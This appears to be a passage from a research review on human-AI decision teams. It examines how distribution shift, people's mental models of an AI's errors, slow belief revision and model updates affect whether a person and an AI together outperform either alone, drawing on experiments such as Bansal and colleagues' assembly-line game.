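The study's control group gives a reason to doubt this. In ICPSR, agreement with the AI fell just as clearly among people who had no access to it, so they can't have been reacting to it. Their judgments diverged more from the AI's when the defendant was young. In COMPAS, agreement fell significantly in only one of the three groups that saw the AI's predictions. The shift seems to have made human and AI errors overlap less, which creates an opportunity for complementarity, but there is little sign that people knew when to rely on the AI and when not to.

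On BIOS, participants agreed with the AI slightly more on short biographies, where it was less accurate. Liu and colleagues suggest that people felt less confident with so little text. If so, their doubt was misplaced, since unaided people were more accurate on the short biographies. The extra agreement did no harm here because most of it was with correct predictions.

Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied how people rely on machine-learning models under covariate shift, where the mix of cases changes. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, call it surprising that people in the study relied on the model more for out-of-distribution cases, where it was less accurate. According to Liu and colleagues, the study concerned people who were aware of the shift. If that is right, telling staff that the cases have changed may not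 be enough to prevent this. People probably relied on the model more because unfamiliar cases are hard for them too, and people who feel unsure look for advice.

People who can correct an AI on unusual cases may struggle when those cases are mixed with ordinary ones. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, participants adjusted an AI's numerical predictions, and outliers needed larger adjustments. Participants who saw a mixture adjusted both kinds of case by amounts that were too similar. Their answers were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of participants who saw only ordinary cases or only outliers, so the difficulty seems to lie in switching between the two kinds. Real shifts in the data usually produce a mixture, because the old kinds of case keep arriving.

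The AI's output may not show that a case is unfamiliar either. Google PAIR, a research group that studies how people use AI, built a demonstration in which a model trained to recognise handwritten digits classifies anything the user draws as a digit, because it can only output digits. Some models become less confident as their inputs get stranger, so a low confidence score is worth heeding, but a high one doesn't prove that the case is familiar.

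In many jobs, people also learn the true answers late or never. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people then judge a model by how often it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about. This check will miss a shift that affects only the cases they find difficult, or one that causes the person and the AI to make the same mistake.

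Working out what has changed can take software and time that a radiologist with a queue of patients doesn't have. In *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data* (2021), participants used purpose-built software to compare sets of images, and spent 10 to 20 minutes on each comparison before listing up to five differences they believed they had found.

### Visible and invisible shift

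These findings suggest a distinction between visible and invisible shifts. A shift is visible if the person can tell from the case itself that the AI is less reliable on it, and invisible if the affected cases look just like those the AI handles well. This depends partly on what the person knows, so the same shift can be visible to one person and invisible to another.

Both concept shift and covariate shift can be visible or invisible to the people working with the AI. When parliament raises the income limit for a benefit, the right answers change (concept shift), but staff who have read the new rules can see which applications are affected. When a hospital buys a new scanner, the right diagnosis for each patient stays the same (covariate shift), but if the scanner alters its images in ways that no radiologist can see, the AI may start to fail without anyone knowing why.

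In the two-region illustration, increasing the share of unusual cases was a visible shift, because the person still recognised them. If the mix instead stays at the original 80% routine cases, but the AI's accuracy on cases that still look routine falls from 95% to 70% without the person noticing, the team keeps following the AI on these cases and scores 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 80 = 72%. The human alone would score 80%, so the complementarity gap is −8 points.

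A manager might not notice this. The AI alone would now score 68%, so the team is still 4 points ahead of it, as before the shift. The team and the AI make the same mistakes on routine-looking cases, so comparing their scores can't show that those mistakes have become more common. The manager would need the true answers, or a recent baseline of the staff working unaided, to discover that the staff would do better without the AI.

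To see how much noticing the change helps, suppose the AI's 70% accuracy is an average over two equal groups of cases. The AI is still right on 95% of one group but on only 45% of the other, perhaps because a change in the law has reversed many of the answers. The person is still right on 80% of all cases. The team's score then depends on what the person knows.

| What the person knows | How the team decides | Team | Gap |
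|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the shift | AI decides all routine-looking cases, human the rest | 72% | −8 |
| That the AI has become unreliable on routine cases, but not on which | Human decides everything | 80% | 0 |
| Which routine cases are affected | AI decides the unaffected ones, human the rest | 86% | +6 |

The AI makes the same errors in all three rows. A general warning that it has got worse would protect the organisation from a bad outcome, but the organisation would also lose the AI's help. The argument that shift favours complementarity holds only in the last row, where the person knows which cases to take over.

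Software can sometimes detect a shift. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) explored detectors that flag unfamiliar data for models that diagnose conditions such as skin cancer and Parkinson's disease. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) proposes sending the human every case that such a detector flags. Because the detector checks whether a case resembles the training data, it might catch the new scanner but would miss the new income limit, which leaves the applications looking the same as before.

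Handing flagged cases to the human helps only if the human is more accurate on them than the AI. If the human is right on 50% of those cases and the AI on 60%, the team would do better to leave them with the AI.

### Marking in advance where the AI may act

Lai and colleagues tried a different approach, which they call conditional delegation. Before an AI starts work, people inspect it on new data and mark where it may act. This suits jobs with too many small decisions for a person to check each one, such as moderating online comments. The researchers had once let a version of their model report comments on a Reddit forum, and the moderators asked them to shut it down because so many of its reports were wrong.

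In the experiment, crowdworkers acted as moderators and each chose at least ten keywords. The system would report a comment only if it contained one of the keywords and the model classified it as toxic. The model was trained on about 70,000 Wikipedia comments. Half of the participants chose keywords for other Wikipedia comments and half for Reddit comments, which were out of distribution. Participants could search the comments but didn't see the true labels. The researchers recruited 240 people and analysed the results from 234.

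The model was much worse on Reddit. Even when it reported only comments it rated at least 93% likely to be toxic, just 58% of those comments were toxic (its precision).

For comparison, one group on each site chose keywords without AI, and the system would report every comment that contained them. These keyword rules represent what the human could do alone. On both sites, the model was more precise when restricted to comments containing people's keywords than when it could act on any comment. On Wikipedia, the restricted model was also more precise than the keyword rules, a result that Lai and colleagues count as complementarity. On Reddit, it had no significant advantage over the rules. Participants who saw the most explanation of the model chose less precise sets of keywords than those who had no AI.

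So complementarity appeared on the familiar data and disappeared on the unfamiliar data, the reverse of what the argument predicts. How well the human and the AI performed before the shift may explain the difference. In the tasks about defendants, the AI began ahead of the human and the shift brought it roughly level. In the moderation task, the AI was already of limited use, and the shift left it so weak that simple keyword rules did as well or better. A shift can help a team by exposing AI weaknesses that the human can cover, but one that weakens the AI too much leaves it with too little to contribute.

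The model also seems to have misled some people. One common swear word is a good sign of abuse on Wikipedia but often harmless on Reddit. More than half of the Reddit participants who saw the model's predictions chose it as a keyword, but it wasn't among the ten most popular choices of those who worked without the model. People didn't seem to be more careful on Reddit, where they took about as much time and as many actions as on Wikipedia. However, each person saw only one site, so those on Reddit couldn't have known that the model did better on Wikipedia.

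The evidence for complementarity on Wikipedia also has a weakness, because precision ignores the toxic comments that the system fails to report. A model restricted to a few keywords reports fewer comments than an unrestricted one, so some of its higher precision may come from skipping difficult comments. A moderator with limited time might accept fewer reports in exchange for higher precision, but higher precision doesn't show that the team would make fewer errors across all the comments.

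The researchers also tested the keywords on the same comments that participants had looked at while choosing them. This resembles introducing an AI carefully at a new site, where staff first try it out on local data. The experiment doesn't show how long the keywords would remain useful. Slang changes, and people who want to avoid moderation change it on purpose, so someone would have to keep revising the list.

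### What carries over to newer models

The experiments on defendants, biographies and comments used an earlier generation of AI. A linear classifier trained only on long biographies may be less accurate on short ones, but a current language model has learned from texts of every length. Splits like these would probably reduce its accuracy much less.

Some cases still differ from what current models were trained on, but people may find these cases harder to identify. Anyone who knew that the ICPSR model had learned only from defendants aged 25 or over could have been wary of its predictions about a 20-year-old. Hardly anyone who uses a language model knows what its training data left out, and the model may write just as fluently about a subject it handles badly. Byun and Wilder's 2026 test on forecasts by GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini also suggests that failures on unfamiliar cases are hard to anticipate.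 Changes in how the human and AI forecasts related to each other poorly predicted where weights for combining them, learned on other topics, would fail.

A hospital that adopts an AI developed elsewhere is safest assuming that some of the shift will be invisible. It could have its radiologists read a sample of local scans without the AI, run the AI on the same scans, and compare both with the confirmed diagnoses. If the AI does worse than expected, sorting its errors by scanner, age group and type of disease may reveal a pattern that radiologists can learn to recognise. If sorting reveals no pattern, they will know only that the AI is less reliable than they thought, as in the middle row of the table.

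## How people form and revise their picture of an AI's errors

Few organisations audit an AI as carefully as that hospital would. Most people work out for themselves where an AI fails, from whichever of its answers they can check.

People can trust an AI the right amount on average without knowing where it fails. In the two-region illustration, someone who correctly believes that the AI is 88% accurate, but thinks its errors are spread evenly over all cases, will follow it everywhere. The complementarity gap is then zero, because they don't know that the errors are concentrated in the unusual cases.

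### Learning the error boundary from experience

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) treats a person's mental model of an AI as a guess at the AI's error boundary. The person can base this guess only on features they can see. If two cases look the same to a doctor but differ in a lab value that only the AI receives, the AI may seem to fail at random.

To study how people learn the boundary between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong, researchers built a game in which crowdworkers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. The objects differed in features such as colour, shape and size. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers could learn when the AI erred but could not become experts at spotting defects themselves. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object, and the worker could accept it or press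 a "compute" button, which supplied the right one. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, while computing earned nothing, so accepting paid on average only when Marvin had more than an 80% chance of being right. Workers saw the result after every object.

On average, workers got closer to the best possible choices as the rounds went on, but one worker's log shows how uneven this learning could be. The game showed her the size, shape and colour of each object, and Marvin, the AI, failed on small circles of any colour. She first learned to overrule it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She learned about those too, but later made a mistake on another small red one. Only after about 45 rounds did she settle on the rule that small circles were the problem.

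Bansal and colleagues varied how simple the error boundary was to state, which they call its parsimony. Workers earned less when Marvin failed on "red squares and small circles" than when it failed only on "red squares". They also generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, which gave them more possible rules to consider. But with the number of features fixed, they earned more when the rule combined more features. A rule about small red squares covers fewer objects than one about red squares, so Marvin failed less often. Earnings therefore depended partly on how common the errors were, and adding a second clause, such as "small circles", may have lowered earnings partly because it made Marvin fail more often.

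The researchers also varied stochasticity, or how inconsistently errors occur within a region. In some versions, Marvin failed on all, 85% or 70% of the objects covered by the rule and never on any others. Workers' choices improved over time in these versions, although less regular errors made the boundary harder to learn. In another version, Marvin failed on 85% of the objects covered by the rule and 15% of the rest, and the share of workers who made the best choice stayed close to 50%.

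The pay may explain part of this failure, because workers who gave up on Marvin lost little. With a 15% chance of error, accepting Marvin's answer earns 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents when Marvin is never wrong.

In other ways, the game probably makes people look better at learning than they are. Each version had 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter. This was meant to remove people who weren't trying, but it may also have removed some who tried and failed. Workers also had immediate feedback and a button that was never wrong. Evidence on this question is still thin. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), little research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

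Bansal and colleagues conclude that a slightly less accurate AI can make a better team if people can learn its error boundary more easily. A clean boundary should also make change easier to notice. A single failure on a routine case is a strong sign that something has changed if the AI has never failed on such cases before, but it means very little if the AI already fails on 15% of them.

### Generalising from a few answers

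People who use a language model for many kinds of work can't check it on every kind, so they guess from a few answers how it will do on other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, describe this guessing as a human generalization function, which takes one question and the model's answer and returns the person's belief that the model will answer another question correctly.

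In a survey, participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't change it. The researchers therefore looked for pairs that were more likely to change people's minds, and collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks.

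A statistical model built from these data predicts how people generalise. For example, seeing a wrong answer in chemistry will probably change what someone expects on a question about metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom won't affect what they expect in arithmetic. These would be sensible inferences about a person, but language models can have much stranger gaps in ability. Llama-2 70B, released in 2023, worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of players swapping positions in one football puzzle but not in another that was worded almost identically.

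Gaps like these can make a more capable model do worse in practice, because people choose what to use a model for. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Users of the first soon see its limits and give it only arithmetic, which it always gets right. Users of the second conclude that it is good at maths and give it everything. If the three kinds of question are equally common, the second model gets a third of them wrong, even though it can do everything the first can.

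The evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. The paper compares the predicted beliefs with the actual answers of eight language models, all now out of date. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally, and worst when wrong answers counted 99 times as much. But in the second case it scored 0.379 and the best model scored 0.392, a difference that is hard to estimate reliably from 500 sampled pairs of questions.

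People also tend to assume that an AI's ability in one area indicates its ability in others. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, asked 203 people to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of another player, which was either a person or an AI. The researchers had matched the accuracy of the AIs and the people in each topic. Two thirds of participants then saw the actual scores.

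The researchers analysed participants' estimates with item response theory, a method from educational testing that explains a test score by the difference between the test-taker's ability and the difficulty of the questions. Here, the ability was the one participants attributed to the other player. Assuming a separate ability for each topic predicted the estimates better than assuming one general ability, so participants did form some idea of the AI's strengths and weaknesses. But they expected its abilities to be much more closely correlated than a person's, although the true correlations were similar. After one round with a low-accuracy AI, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including maths and video games, where their estimates had already been too low.

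Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, found a similar spillover between tasks. Their 240 participants used one simulated assistant to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about images. Participants who rated its accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with a rating about 3 points higher. The researchers treat any such spillover as irrational, which seems too strict, because success at one task is usually some evidence of general ability. In this case, though, it was misleading, because the assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar and 90% on images.

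### How quickly people revise their beliefs

Biswas and colleagues also measured how far people move after each new outcome. Participants did ten cases of each task. After each case, they saw the right answer and said how likely the assistant was to be right next time. Before each task, they had also said what they would believe if its next answer turned out right, and what they would believe if it turned out wrong. These replies show how firmly a person holds their starting belief, which the researchers express as a number n0 of imaginary cases already seen. After case t, an ideal Bayesian would change their belief by

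(outcome − current belief) / (n0 + t),

where the outcome is 1 if the assistant was right and 0 if it was wrong. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far (0.52 of the Bayesian step). They revised their beliefs much less than their own replies to the hypothetical questions implied.

In the trivia experiment, participants' estimates of the other player changed quickly over the first four to six sets and then slowly. Participants who saw no scores expected the AI to beat them by 3 points out of 12, but another person to beat them by only 0.8. Participants who saw scores still rated the more accurate AIs about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people after 15 sets. First impressions may also affect how well people learn. Kelly and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people predicted an AI's performance more accurately if their first impression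 of it was good.

Errors seem to change people's minds more often than successes do. In the model built by Vafa and colleagues, people have a 46% chance of revising their belief after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. Trust can also take time to recover. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), 38 people rated their trust in a robot before and after it broke that trust. By the end, those who had heard an explanation trusted it almost as much as before, while the others still trusted it significantly less. But these ratings don't show whether either group could tell when the robot would break their trust again.

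People can only react to errors that they find out about. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for particular answers. In one experiment with 420 students, the assistant was either right about all of the first four questions or wrong about all of them. It then argued against a correct answer that the student was very sure of (95% confident on average). Some students learned the correct answer after each question and others didn't. The table shows how many of the students who talked with the assistant gave up their correct answer on the last question.

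| The assistant's first four answers | Students learned the correct answers | Students didn't learn them |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

An earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues used questions that students were unsure about. When the students didn't learn the correct answers, the assistant's record made no significant difference to how often it persuaded them. It persuaded 90% of them after being right four times and 89% after being wrong four times.

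Jones and colleagues conclude that trust starts high and falls only when people see evidence of errors. The figures for unsure students fit this, but the table suggests that a verified record of success can also increase reliance. That reliance didn't help students here, as two thirds of those who had watched the assistant get four answers right then gave up a correct answer on its advice. They had judged its record accurately but couldn't tell that it was wrong this time.

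What people say about an AI is also a poor guide to how they use it. The unsure students who never learned the correct answers still rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often than the always-right one, yet they followed both equally. In *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that checked a language model's claims against evidence in research papers lowered people's trust in the model but did not significantly reduce their reliance on it. Some respondents to the survey in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said they checked everything a language model wrote, but also reported accepting its summaries uncritically.

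### How slow justified revision is

Even a perfect learner would need many cases to notice some changes. In the earlier example, an AI's accuracy on routine-looking cases falls from 95% to 70%. Suppose the person starts with odds of 19 to 1 that the AI is still 95% accurate on these cases rather than 70%. They would need enough evidence to reverse those odds to 19 to 1 in favor of 70%.

If someone is unsure whether an AI is right 95% or 70% of the time, each known outcome multiplies the odds in favour of 95% by the ratio of its probabilities under the two accuracy rates. A right answer multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.70 = 1.36, and a wrong answer divides them by 0.30/0.05 = 6. One wrong answer therefore cancels out nearly six right ones, so people who expect an AI to be reliable have good reason to react more strongly to its errors than to its right answers.

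Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A wrong answer moves the log odds 1.792 towards the truth and a right one moves them 0.305 away from it. Since 30% of the answers are wrong, the average movement per case is

0.3 × 1.792 − 0.7 × 0.305 = 0.324.

The whole distance is 2 × ln 19 = 5.89. Each case provides 0.324 of evidence on average, so covering that distance takes 5.89/0.324, or about 18 cases. If the person learns the outcome of only one case in ten, it takes about 180.

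They should stop following the AI well before that. If their own accuracy is 80%, they do better to decide for themselves once the probability that the AI is still 95% reliable drops below 40%. The log odds have to move only 3.35 to reach that point, which takes about 10 known outcomes. In the last row of the table, the person gives each outcome only half its proper weight. This applies the result from Biswas and colleagues only roughly, because they measured revisions in percentage points rather than log odds.

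| What the person reaches | Cases needed if every outcome is known | Cases needed if one in ten is known |
|---|---|---|
| The point where they should take over | 10 | 100 |
| Odds of 19 to 1 that the AI is only 70% reliable | 18 | 180 |
| The same odds, giving outcomes half their weight | 36 | 360 |

Until people take over from the AI, following it lowers their accuracy by 10 percentage points. This leads to about one extra mistake if they learn every outcome, and about ten if they learn only one outcome in ten. It would be unfair to blame these mistakes on stubbornness, because an ideal reasoner with the same information would have made them too.

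These numbers apply to one kind of case. If the AI has become unreliable on a kind that makes up a twentieth of the work, a person would have to handle about 360 cases to learn 18 outcomes of that kind with full feedback, and about 3,600 if they learn one outcome in ten. At 20 cases a day, 3,600 cases would take 180 working days, even if the person knew from the start which kind of case to watch.

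The calculation also assumes that the known outcomes are a fair sample, which they often aren't. People wrongly refused a benefit may appeal, but those who wrongly receive one have little reason to report the error, so a benefits officer could handle thousands of applications without discovering that the AI has started to approve too many.

### Users followed over weeks and months

Studies that follow the same people for longer than the usual single session mostly find that their opinion of the AI improves. Participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) rated a chatbot as more competent and useful with each session, whichever version they used. Participants in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) came to see AI as more dependable for solving problems over the study's three waves, but grew more cautious about the safety of their data. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining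 Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI more even though they recognised its imperfections.

*Authorship Drift* (2026) tracked 302 people's trust in a language model as they used it for a single piece of writing. Trust stayed stable for 76.5% of them and rose for 15.6%, while 1% showed a lasting decrease. By contrast, in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), an experiment on the effects of showing people a model's limitations, trust fell as participants worked through 15 cases.

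Growing trust may mean that users have learned what the AI does well and now use it mainly for that, or that they haven't noticed its mistakes. The second explanation is plausible given how Jones and colleagues' students behaved without feedback. Researchers can't tell which is right from ratings of competence. They would have to show long-term users new cases every few weeks and ask them to predict which ones the AI will get wrong. Even *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), which tested the same 67 people three times over four weeks, measured how well they could spot false news, not how well they could spot the AI's errors.

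### Teaching people where an AI fails

An organisation that already knows where its AI fails could tell the people who use it. The worker who took 45 rounds to learn about small circles could have learned the rule from one sentence. Bansal and colleagues suggest explaining the error boundary to users, or giving them a scratchpad that summarises the errors seen so far. Kelly and colleagues propose a primer for people about to start working with an AI, and Biswas and colleagues suggest displaying the AI's reliability separately for each kind of task.

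A general warning isn't enough, because people have to know which advice to reject. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, the researchers couldn't reliably estimate whether participants' trust came to match the model's actual trustworthiness as they gained experience. The case for teaching people about an AI's errors therefore rests mostly on evidence that people do better when they know where the AI goes wrong, and much less on trials of particular lessons.

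To teach people when an AI is likely to be wrong, someone must also be able to describe those cases. Language models make this harder because they may answer the same question differently on different attempts. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) hypothesizes that a single, definitive-looking answer hides this variability and leads users to think the model is more certain than it is. Showing several answers would reveal some of the variability, though a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

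Where feedback is rare, colleagues can learn faster by pooling it. If ten benefits officers each find out how two applications of the same kind turned out, none of them has enough evidence to change their mind about the AI. Together they have 20 outcomes, about as many as the ideal reasoner needed. Someone has to collect the outcomes and share them with the group, and the lesson holds only until the supplier changes the model.

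## What happens when the AI is updated

People who work with an AI learn which errors one version of it makes. When the developer replaces that version, the team can perform worse even though the new one is more accurate. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* and its shorter version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Their example is a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will be readmitted after discharge, so that she can enrol them in a costly support programme. The AI is 95% accurate, and over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may accept the wrong predictions.

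An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Among 1,000 patients, the old AI makes 50 errors and the new one makes 20. Suppose the doctor used to correct 40 of the 50 errors, which left 10 wrong decisions. If all 20 of the new AI's errors concern elderly patients, and she doesn't question its predictions for them, she now makes 20 wrong decisions, twice as many as with the less accurate AI.

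### Measuring and training for compatibility

Update compatibility is how far a new version stays right on the cases the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues measure it with a score:

C = (number of cases both versions get right) / (number of cases the old version gets right).

A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. But an update can score high and still do harm. In the doctor's case, the old AI was right about 95 of every 100 patients and the new one is wrong about only 2, so the new one must still be right about at least 93 of those 95. The score is therefore at least 0.979, even if the doctor's errors double. Because the score is an average over all cases, it doesn't measure whether the new errors fall where the person has stopped checking, which is what the harm depends on.

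A stricter concept, local compatibility, captures this better. An update is locally compatible with a person's mental model if the new version is right in every case where the old one was right and the person trusted it. Bansal and colleagues use the overall score instead because developers with thousands of users can hardly track what each of them trusts.

To test whether ordinary retraining introduces new errors, they simulated updates on three prediction tasks. They trained an old model on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. The table gives each model's area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that it rates a random person who reoffended, defaulted or died as a higher risk than a random person who didn't. Guessing would give 0.5.

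| Task | Type of model | Old model | New model | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Loan default | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Loan default | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

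These scores are surprisingly low. By the formula, 0.40 means that the new model got 60% of the old model's correct answers wrong. It could be right on 70% of all cases only if the old model was right on at most half. Bansal and colleagues also write that the score would be 0 if all the new model's errors were new. That fits a different measure, the share of the new model's errors that the old one also made, rather than their formula. If the table uses that measure, 0.40 means that 60% of the new model's errors were new, which is more plausible. Either way, retraining introduced many new errors, though a model trained on only 200 examples is crude and most real updates probably change less.

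Developers normally train a model to minimise a loss that ignores earlier versions. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for new errors, which they call dissonance:

new loss = L + λ·D.

L is the ordinary loss, here the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right answer. D equals L on cases the old model got right, and zero on all others. With λ set to 1, a mistake on a case the old model got right counts double. A higher λ makes the new model more compatible but limits how much it can improve on other cases. In their tests with logistic regression, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy slightly, and further gains reduced it more. Two other penalties, which made the new model imitate the old one's probabilities, worked less well because the old model's confidence was unreliable.

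### How an update affects the people using the AI

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect on people with their assembly-line game, in which an AI called Marvin recommends an answer for each object. After round 75 of 150, they raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the error boundary stayed the same or shrank, for example from blue squares to small blue squares. For others, the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right.

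Compatible updates, which introduced no new errors, raised workers' earnings. Workers whose AI made new errors after an update earned less than those whose AI never changed, because they had to relearn which cases the AI got wrong.

The payment scheme made this outcome likely. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. A worker who knew the boundary perfectly could earn an average of 3.2 cents a round before the update and 3.4 cents after it, so the better AI was worth at most 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds. Accepting a single new error would lose more than that. The researchers chose these payments to imitate high-stakes decisions. A larger improvement in accuracy, or a smaller penalty for mistakes, could make the same disruption worthwhile.

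Such losses can last even after people have updated their mental models, as the two-region illustration shows. *A moving target in AI-assisted decisionmaking* (Hatherley, 2025) describes them as temporary, with the team returning to its earlier level once people have made that update. This fits the game, where workers can add something wherever Marvin fails because the "compute" button is always right.

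In that example, the human is right on 80% of both routine and unusual cases, and the team follows the AI only on routine ones. The supplier then releases a version that is right on 90% of routine cases and 95% of unusual ones, which raises the AI's overall accuracy from 88% to 91%. The table compares this update with two others that would also reach 91%.

| Update | AI on routine cases | AI on unusual cases | AI alone | Team | Gap |
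|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% | 88% | 92% | +4 |
| Worse on routine, better on unusual; user keeps old beliefs | 90% | 95% | 91% | 88% | −3 |
| The same update; user has learned the new boundary | 90% | 95% | 91% | 91% | 0 |
| Better on unusual cases only | 95% | 75% | 91% | 92% | +1 |
| Better on routine cases only | 98.75% | 60% | 91% | 95% | +4 |

A user who keeps the old beliefs drops from 92% to 88%. The user can recover three of those four points by learning to follow the AI everywhere. The fourth is permanently lost because the human is no longer better than the AI on unusual cases, so even a user with perfect knowledge of the new AI can only match it.

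The last two updates could both have a perfect compatibility score, since neither need introduce new errors, but only one helps the team. Making the AI better on unusual cases doesn't change the team's score as long as the human decides those cases and still judges them better than the AI. Making it better on routine cases, where the team relies on it, raises the team's score by 3 points. In a related result for a simple setting, Bansal (2021) proved in *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* that taking the user's mental model into account during training can produce a better team than training the most accurate AI.

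Compatibility therefore protects the team's accuracy better than it protects complementarity. If people keep deciding as before, an update that adds no new errors can't lower the team's accuracy, but it can still make the AI alone more accurate than the team. The earlier update to 85% on unusual cases ended complementarity, even though it could have been perfectly compatible.

### Whether people notice an unannounced update

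People can't relearn the error boundary on purpose if they don't know that the AI has changed. *What Lies Beneath* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) tested whether people notice. Each of 252 crowdworkers did eight searches for other photographs of someone in a Civil War portrait. For each search, the software randomly used one of two Microsoft face-recognition models, released in 2017 and 2021. After every search but the first, participants said whether they thought the model was the same as in the previous search.

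Participants were right 48.9% of the time, about as often as by guessing. They reported a change in 57% of cases where the model had changed and in 62% of cases where it hadn't. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that participants were better at recognising changes than continuity, but these figures seem to show only a tendency to answer "changed". The poor accuracy is surprising because the old model returned an average of 378 results per search and the new one 20, and participants could see both counts when they made the comparison.

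They changed their behaviour anyway. With the new model, they spent about 17 seconds less on each search, looked through fewer results and were more willing to declare a match. Whether they believed the model had changed made almost no difference to what they did. They seem to have responded to the search results without forming any view about the model.

Participants found 62.6% of the true matches in the new model's results and 56.1% of those in the old model's, and their precision (the share of declared matches that were correct) stayed at about 81%. The researchers describe this improvement in people's performance as minimal, but the figures leave out true matches that a model never retrieved. In a separate benchmark, the new model retrieved 76% of true matches and the old one 54%. Multiplying these rates by the participants' rates suggests that people found roughly 48% of all true matches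 with the new model and 30% with the old one, a large gain even though nobody could reliably detect the update.

The experiment provides little evidence about someone like the doctor, who relies on beliefs formed over a year. The model could change from one search to the next, so participants had no time to learn either version's weaknesses. The experiment does show that people can benefit from a silent update when the benefit doesn't depend on knowing where the AI fails.

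Changes in an AI's manner may be easier to spot. Mohanty and colleagues mention a backlash from Replika users after updates changed how the companion chatbot conversed, and Reddit discussions about apparent changes in GitHub Copilot's code suggestions. Such complaints are weak evidence about accuracy, because participants in the experiment often reported changes that hadn't happened.

### What people conclude from an announced update

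People who are told that an AI has been updated know to look for changes, but they may misread what they find. In an experiment in *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023), participants judged, with an AI's help, whether 15 mushrooms were poisonous, then judged 15 more after the researchers told them the AI had been updated. Everyone received the same recommendations throughout, and only the explanations after the update differed between groups. Each explanation named the two features that had counted most towards the AI's prediction.

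The 361 participants in the analysis generally perceived a change when the explanations had changed, but this had no reliable effect on how often they followed the AI. Among the 98 who had best understood the original explanations, those who perceived a larger change also tended to think that the AI had become more accurate. They had no good reason to think so, because nobody had told them the right answers, and Wang and Yin had produced the new explanations by retraining the model on different samples of the data, in one case mostly mushrooms with smooth caps.

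A second experiment concerned loan defaults, which people already have ideas about. Participants reported more trust and satisfaction when the new explanations fit those ideas better, and less when they fit worse. The researchers again found no reliable effect on how often people followed the AI's advice.

Mohanty and colleagues saw similar guesswork in a two-week diary study with ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying people in old photographs. The users could switch between the two face-recognition models and knew which was new, but not how they differed. One believed that the old model focused more on facial features, while another thought the new one was better at matching eyes, ears and mouths. A third thought the new model also read words attached to the photographs. Announcing a new version without saying what changed seems to lead people to guess at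 the differences.

### How long relearning takes

The earlier calculation of how quickly an ideal reasoner should revise their beliefs also applies to updates. Suppose a user is right on 80% of unusual cases and starts with odds of 19 to 1 that the updated AI is still right on 60% of them rather than 95%. They should start following the AI on those cases once the probability that it has improved exceeds 57%, because its expected accuracy is then higher than their own. To reach that point, the log odds that it has improved must rise by 3.23. If it has improved, each unusual case whose outcome the user learns raises the log odds by 0.33 on average, so the user needs about 10 such cases.

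Only one case in five is unusual, so the user handles about 50 cases before reaching that point, or about 500 if they find out the outcome of only one case in ten. At 20 cases a day, 500 cases take 25 working days. A supplier that released a comparable update every month would replace the model before this user had caught up.

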